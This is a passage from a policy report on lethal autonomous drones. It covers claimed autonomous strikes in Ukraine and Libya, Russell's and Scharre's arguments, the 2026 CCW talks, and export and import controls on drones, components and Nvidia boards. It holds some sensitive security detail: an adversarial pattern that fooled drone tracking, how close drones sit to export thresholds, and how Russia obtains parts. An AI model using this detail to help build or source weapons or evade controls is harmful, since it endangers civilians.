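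Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, described an earlier attack on soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that piloted drones flew over afterwards, and that observers concluded the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The account rests on one manufacturer's word and on observations of the scene after the attack.

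The best-known disputed case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before, as forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued them. The panel named among the weapons the Kargu-2, a Turkish multicopter that explodes on its target, and described it as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in any particular attack or had killed anybody, though many people took the report as describing the first autonomous killing. Its sentence about the attacks also covered ordinary remotely piloted aircraft. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that an operator has to approve each strike. The Libyan evidence concerns what the weapon could do, whereas investigators in Zaporizhzhia had computers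 and code to examine.

### Russell's argument about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in a 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that the number of autonomous weapons one person could use is a greater danger than the risk that they hit the wrong target. He thinks both sides of the debate worry too much about the second problem.

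He first argues that autonomous weapons are feasible. Such a weapon must be able to move, perceive its surroundings, make tactical decisions and carry something lethal. He writes that all of these capabilities existed by 2015, in quadcopters, self-driving cars, video-game AI and armed drones. Events in Ukraine support him, at least for drones the size of a Molniya. The weapon he imagines is smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and fitting useful range and computing power into something that small is harder.

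Next comes reliability. A self-driving car must hardly ever make a mistake, but Russell considers a weapon that works 80 percent of the time perfectly adequate by military standards. If failure matters, an army can send three. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2 percent.

This holds only if the failures are independent, and drones that run the same software tend to fail together. A decoy that fools one will probably fool all three. If half of the failures have a shared cause like this, all three drones fail together in 10 percent of attacks, and in the other 90 percent each drone fails one time in nine. The chance of at least one success is then 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)³), or about 90 percent. If every failure is shared, three drones are no more likely to succeed than one.

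Xie and colleagues found a weakness of this sort in subject tracking. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking software misjudge the person's distance, so the drone came closer. It worked to some degree on all three commercial drones they tried. Still, Russell's argument doesn't depend on the 99.2 percent figure, because 80 percent would be enough for an attacker who wants to kill many people and doesn't much care which ones.

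The last premise is that these weapons don't each need a human supervisor. Every remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. Without that limit, Russell writes, someone could launch a million small drones from a shipping container at once. He concludes that the drones would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction, which could kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or the members of one ethnic group. Unlike a nuclear war, such an attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

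Terminal guidance makes pilots quicker to train, in as little as half an hour according to CSIS. Each attack still takes a person's time, which acts as a safeguard by limiting the number of attacks. Drones that select their own targets remove that limit, although people would still have to build, transport and launch them.

### Scharre's objections to "Slaughterbots"

Russell put his argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which premiered at a CCW meeting in November 2017. In it, a company boss shows off a tiny killer quadcopter, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them against politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, replied a month later in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that small autonomous drones were technically possible and that terrorists might use a few crude ones, but he did not believe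 the mass attacks were plausible. He argued that governments had little reason to mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, and that they usually manage to keep advanced military weapons away from terrorists. He added that defences would develop and that a very small charge cannot get through much of a barrier.

The war in Ukraine has weakened Scharre's doubts about governments making thousands of drones more than his doubts about terrorists having them. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, estimates that Russia made about two million small FPV attack drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million. Radio jamming, the cheapest defence, does not work against a drone without a radio. But these are larger machines that armies bought to fight other armies, and nets, guns and interceptors still work against them. Ukraine shot down a self-targeting Molniya within days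 of the Zaporizhzhia strike.

### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

American and British delegates at the CCW have argued that automated target identification could reduce the risk to civilians by making attacks faster and more accurate. A machine does not panic or tire, and if it recognized military vehicles better than a frightened young soldier does, it might make fewer mistakes. An army could also program it not to attack people or civilian cars.

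Russell replies that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons as they use piloted drones. If more groups used them, more often and in more confusing places, civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon were more accurate. The problem in Kherson was different. Pilots there could see that they were attacking civilians, so better recognition would not have helped. Software that refused such targets might have helped, but the army that ordered or tolerated the attacks would also choose the software. Local air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia said Russia's autonomous tests there concentrated on gas station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices.

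Responsibility is also harder to trace when a drone selects its own targets. There is no pilot whose view could reveal intent, so investigators would have to look at the people who trained and launched the drone. Supporters of these weapons say that existing law on criminal intent and negligence covers those people. That may be right, and a readable list of target categories on the drone's computer could serve as evidence, but an army can easily encrypt the computer in future drones.

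### The November 2026 CCW decision

After five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the CCW agreed early on 21 November 2026 to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should set out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states may keep under regulation, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

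Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, a majority, in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back over the last two days. "Protocol" became "instrument". In the early hours of Saturday, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. Campaigners called the result watered down, but it does commit Russia and the United States to working on a text.

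The decision leaves open whether that text will be binding or prohibit any weapon. Its drafters will also have to decide whether someone who sends a drone to a gas station has selected a target, and whether a pilot must be able to call off an attack after marking a vehicle. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia, which is already testing self-targeting Molniyas on a Ukrainian city, can block any answer it opposes. States that want binding rules sooner could turn to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty without unanimity, but the countries that build these weapons would be free not to join.

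## Export controls on drones and autonomy components

The new CCW talks will run for two years and may not produce a binding text. Until then, governments that want to slow the spread of armed drones mostly have trade rules to work with. An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. It can apply to finished drones, ordinary parts or autonomy components. Autonomy components, such as recognition software and the small computer that runs it, let a drone navigate, recognize things or aim without a pilot.

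| Target | Who makes it | How easily users can replace it | Main export rules now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drones | Mostly DJI, then Autel and others | Easily for strikes, less so for scouting | Licences above endurance thresholds; China also forbids exports for military use |
| Motors, cameras, radios | Many firms, mostly Chinese | Easily, though seldom without Chinese suppliers | China licenses high-performance parts |
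| Onboard AI computers | Nvidia and several rivals | Fairly easily, with some loss of speed | Western bans on sales to Russia; few limits elsewhere |
| Software | Volunteers, companies, armies | Anyone can copy published code | US rules mostly exempt published code; China restricts some drone technology |

Finished drones are the easiest of these to control, because a few companies make most of them and a Mavic is hard to imitate. But armies now want Mavics mainly for scouting, and can assemble strike drones from parts that a rule on finished drones does not cover.

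### The Wassenaar thresholds and the Mavic 3

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that maintains a common list of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Each member writes the list into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Russia and Ukraine are members, but China is not.

The list covers civilian drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's natural sight and have an endurance of an hour or more. It also covers such drones with an endurance of between 30 minutes and an hour if they are designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more. China has used the same endurance figures since 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Changes and Updates to Chinese Export Controls in 2023* (2024). A Chinese customs directory, HSCIQ, gave the same gust figure in August 2026 in its entry for uncrewed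 airships, *自然视距以外可控飞行的无人驾驶飞艇*.

By DJI's specifications, the standard Mavic 3 falls just below the threshold for export controls. DJI gives a maximum flight time of 46 minutes in still air, which is too short for the first test but long enough for the second, so the drone's status depends on its wind rating. That rating is 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h), about 7 percent below the wind threshold. On these figures, a Mavic 3 needs no licence under either the Wassenaar list or China's matching rule.

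The margin is small, and a drone that its maker rates for winds of 12 metres per second may well stay stable in a somewhat stronger gust. DJI's Matrice 400, an industrial drone that can lift 6 kilograms, has the same wind rating and a published flight time of 59 minutes. Whether or not DJI had export rules in mind, sharp thresholds give manufacturers a reason to stay just below them.

FPV strike drones usually fly for well under half an hour, so the list does not cover them. Neither test depends on whether a drone can pick its own target.

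The United States has been loosening its version of these controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased licensing for exports of civilian drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members. In *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, the bureau justified the change by saying that such drones were already widely available from other countries.

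### China's controls since 2023

On 31 July 2023 Chinese agencies announced two sets of controls, to start that September. One was a temporary rule, lasting up to two years, on drones below the older thresholds. According to a translation in sUAS News' *China* (2023), the rule required a licence for a drone that could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kilograms at take-off or 4 kilograms empty, and had at least one listed feature, such as a device for dropping loads or a very sensitive infrared camera. The rule never applied to the Mavic 3, the drone that investigators found most often over Kherson, because it weighs only 895 grams.

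The other notice covered parts, again high-end ones. The Chinese text, circulated by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department, controlled radios only if they were designed for drones above the 2015 thresholds and either had a range of more than 50 kilometres or let one station control more than ten aircraft. According to Global Times' *China expands export controls on drones, reflecting sense of responsibility amid conflicts*, engines have needed a licence since 2024 if their continuous power exceeds 16 kilowatts. That is far more than any small quadcopter needs.

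The clause that matters for small drones bars Chinese exporters from sending any drone abroad if they know or should know that the buyer wants it for military use. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls, pointed out in *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023) that this went further than China's Export Control Law, whose general clause on unlisted goods covers only weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Xinhua reported in *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) that in September 2024 China dropped the temporary rule based on weight and features, kept the ban on military use, and added high-precision inertial sensors to the controlled parts.

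A Chinese trader already breaks the law by knowingly selling a Mavic to someone who will drop grenades from it. But it is hard to prove what the trader knew when the buyer is a Moscow shop that also sells to photographers.

DJI supported the controls and said in August 2023 that it would strictly follow them, according to Global Times' *Chinese dronemakers support government's move to impose export curbs* (2023). Compliance required little of the company because the Mavic 3, Air 3 and Mini 3 all fell below the thresholds, as Yicai Global's *China to Tighten Drone Export Controls* noted a year later.

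### Supply to Ukraine and Russia

China's commerce ministry said the 2023 controls did not target any country. sUAS News suspected at the time that they would mainly hamper Ukraine. The New York Times reported in September 2023 that Chinese companies had shipped about $200,000 worth of drones directly to Ukraine in the first half of the year, compared with $14.5 million to Russia. Ukraine bought many more through European middlemen. The figures end two months before the controls began, so the market already favoured Russia before the new rules took effect.

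Later evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. US intelligence has repeatedly found that Russia buys Chinese drones for military use, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped Mavic sales to Ukraine but still allowed them to Russia. China's foreign ministry responded that China strictly controls dual-use exports. If Zelensky was right, Chinese officials can enforce a ban on military sales when they choose to.

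Evidence of how export controls affected prices is mostly anecdotal. Wartime demand was growing so fast that a higher price for a motor or a thermal camera could not easily be attributed to the controls. They had a clearer effect on what Ukrainian companies decided to make. Losing a Chinese supplier is expensive, but it did not stop production. In March 2025, the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it described as built entirely from Ukrainian components, though the chips and raw materials in such components still largely come from abroad.

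### The American import restrictions

American news about a "DJI ban" usually concerns imports rather than export controls or the Pentagon's blacklist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorize radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. On 22 December 2025, it added all foreign-made drones and critical drone components to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models can no longer get authorization. At the time, the FCC (2025) said that already approved models could stay on sale and that owners could keep flying them.

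The agency relied on a finding by national security officials that foreign drones could allow unauthorized surveillance, data theft and interference with supply chains. DJI said it was disappointed and that officials had shared no evidence, according to DroneDJ's *DJI responds to US drone blacklist decision*. The complaint is fair but limited, because the listing covers every foreign maker and the government never had to prove anything about DJI in particular.

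The agency later exempted drones that the Pentagon has cleared, drones with enough American content, and some foreign makers that promised to move production to the United States. In June 2026 it also let in new Chinese toy drones, which lack the range and sensors of ordinary drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*).

A second proposal would go further by taking approved models off the market. In a notice released on 21 July 2026 and formally published on 3 August, the FCC (2026) proposed to stop imports and sales of foreign drones that it considers "military-grade". A drone would fall into this category if it had any one of seven characteristics, including a thermal camera, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), a take-off weight of 55 pounds or more, or equipment for spraying pesticide. The agency reasons that thermal cameras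 reveal people in darkness or under camouflage, and that lidar can map terrain and help a drone navigate without satellite positioning. Sales to the federal government would remain legal.

The reasoning about the sensors is sound, but "military-grade" is a poor label for some of these drones. DJI's Mini 5 Pro weighs about 250 grams and uses lidar to avoid flying into trees. It would be withdrawn from sale along with the Air 3S and the Avata 360, according to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026). The FCC expects little economic harm, partly because it thinks recreational pilots are unlikely to fly military-grade drones, but many already do under its own definition.

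DJI called the plan a "total reversal". Search teams also rely on thermal cameras, as Timm (2026) argues from professional experience with drones in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*. In *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS* (2026), the FCC refused several requests for more time to comment, including one from the American oil refiners' trade association. According to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, 98.6 percent of respondents opposed the plan, and DJI's American rival Skydio would not fully endorse it. The respondents are not a random sample, but Skydio's reluctance is notable because it stands to gain from the plan. The rule was still a proposal at the start of December 2026.

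Neither measure stops a drone from reaching a battlefield. DJI's factories can sell to the rest of the world whatever Americans may not buy.

### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

The computer in the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was a Jetson Orin, one of a family of small boards that Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and student projects. The cheapest kit in the family costs about $250. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the board to four types of Russian weapon: the Molniya, the V2U attack drone, a version of the long-range Shahed drone and the S-71M cruise missile.

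The board in the missile had a production date of March 2025, so Russia cannot have bought it before the invasion. The boards were still reaching Russia three years after Western governments restricted sales of such electronics. According to DroneXL, Nvidia says the board was never sold in Russia. That may well be true, but Nvidia, like DJI, sells through distributors all over the world, and anyone who can buy a few hundred boards in a third country can ship them to Russia.

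US limits on AI chips for China do not cover the Jetson, because they apply to data-centre processors many times more powerful. Lowering the limit enough to include it would also restrict the chips in ordinary robots and factory cameras. Losing access to the Jetson would still force Russian engineers to rewrite and retest their software for a different computer, which would probably mean months of delay and worse recognition for a while.

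### Russell's case for controlling the aircraft

*Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) argues that targeting software cannot be contained. Commercial drones could already follow a chosen person and dodge obstacles. Russell wrote that once somebody adapts that software for killing, it will inevitably spread worldwide, so the only plausible defence is to control the aircraft. He wanted makers of civilian drones to check their customers, use geofencing and build in hardware kill switches, and intelligence agencies to watch for people stockpiling parts or setting up assembly lines.

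The premise about software has proved largely correct. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), by Righetti and Boulanin, cites Betaflight, a free program for flying multirotor drones that Ukrainian manufacturers now use widely in one-way attack drones. Betaflight steers the aircraft but does not recognize targets. With it, manufacturers don't have to write their own flight software. Righetti and Boulanin also note that Islamic State used open-source software years earlier, partly to counter no-fly zones.

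Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing off robotics research, which they think would be very damaging. They suggest that researchers assess risks before publishing and consider options between full release and secrecy, such as releasing a program in stages or giving full access only to vetted users. This could slow the spread of a new capability, such as coordinated flight by large groups of drones. It is too late to restrict flight-control code this way, because thousands of people already have it.

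Their paper also exposes a weakness in the precedents Russell cites, the rules on nuclear material and industrial chemicals. Few actors can make a nuclear weapon, whereas Righetti and Boulanin think any motivated group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. Unlike uranium, small electric motors are common and have many uses, so buying them raises no suspicion. The chemical rules are the better comparison because they cover substances that ordinary factories buy by the tonne, and inspectors look for quantities that make no commercial sense.

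Russell's three measures for manufacturers differ a good deal in what they could achieve. DJI has shown that a manufacturer can geofence a war zone, but this restricts only drones running DJI's software. Customer checks could catch an order for two thousand drones, though they would miss someone buying two.

The kill switch is the least convincing of the three. A self-targeting drone can operate without a radio, so it may never receive the signal to shut down. A switch that disabled the drone unless its owner regularly renewed permission would avoid that problem, but it would also disable the drones of farmers and rescue teams working far from any network. Because most civilian drones come from China, a kill switch would also give a Chinese company, and perhaps its government, the power to ground police and fire department drones abroad. Washington is unlikely to demand that from DJI while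 it is banning DJI's new models as a security risk.

### Single drones and large stockpiles

Russell concedes that nothing obvious would stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home. He does not think a few would be much worse than the piloted drones that armed groups already have, except perhaps for assassinations. His proposals aim to prevent swarms large enough to kill tens of thousands of people, and the availability of smuggled Mavics and free flight software is a weaker objection to that narrower aim.

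Large orders for drone parts are harder to hide than small ones. Ukraine's target of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025 implied demand for about 18 million motors, assuming all the drones were quadcopters, which need four each. A group that wanted 10,000 drones would need 40,000 motors, or about 0.2 percent of that total, and could hide its orders in the wartime trade without much trouble. A group that wanted a million drones would need 4 million motors, more than a fifth of Ukraine's demand, and manufacturers and customs officers would notice if they were paying attention.

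Controls on bulk purchases could plausibly prevent the largest attacks that Russell describes, but they could still allow smaller attacks far worse than anything an armed group has done with drones so far. These controls matter more as targeting software improves, because once drones need no pilots, the supply of hardware is the main limit left.

The smallest autonomous weapons may be the easiest to restrict. Russell expects that special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres. Designing such a chip takes specialists and a great deal of money, and only a few factories can make advanced ones. A militia can buy a Jetson from a reseller, but it would have trouble ordering a million custom chips without attracting scrutiny.

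Russell's customer checks were not aimed at states. Russia has been able to build small FPV drones on a huge scale, despite some of the broadest sanctions ever imposed on a large economy, largely because Chinese suppliers kept selling it motors, cameras and batteries. China already bans the export of drones for military use. Applying that ban to bulk orders from Russian drone factories, and extending it to the ordinary parts that China's control lists leave out, would do more to limit stockpiles than any threshold for flight endurance or the ability to fly in gusts.
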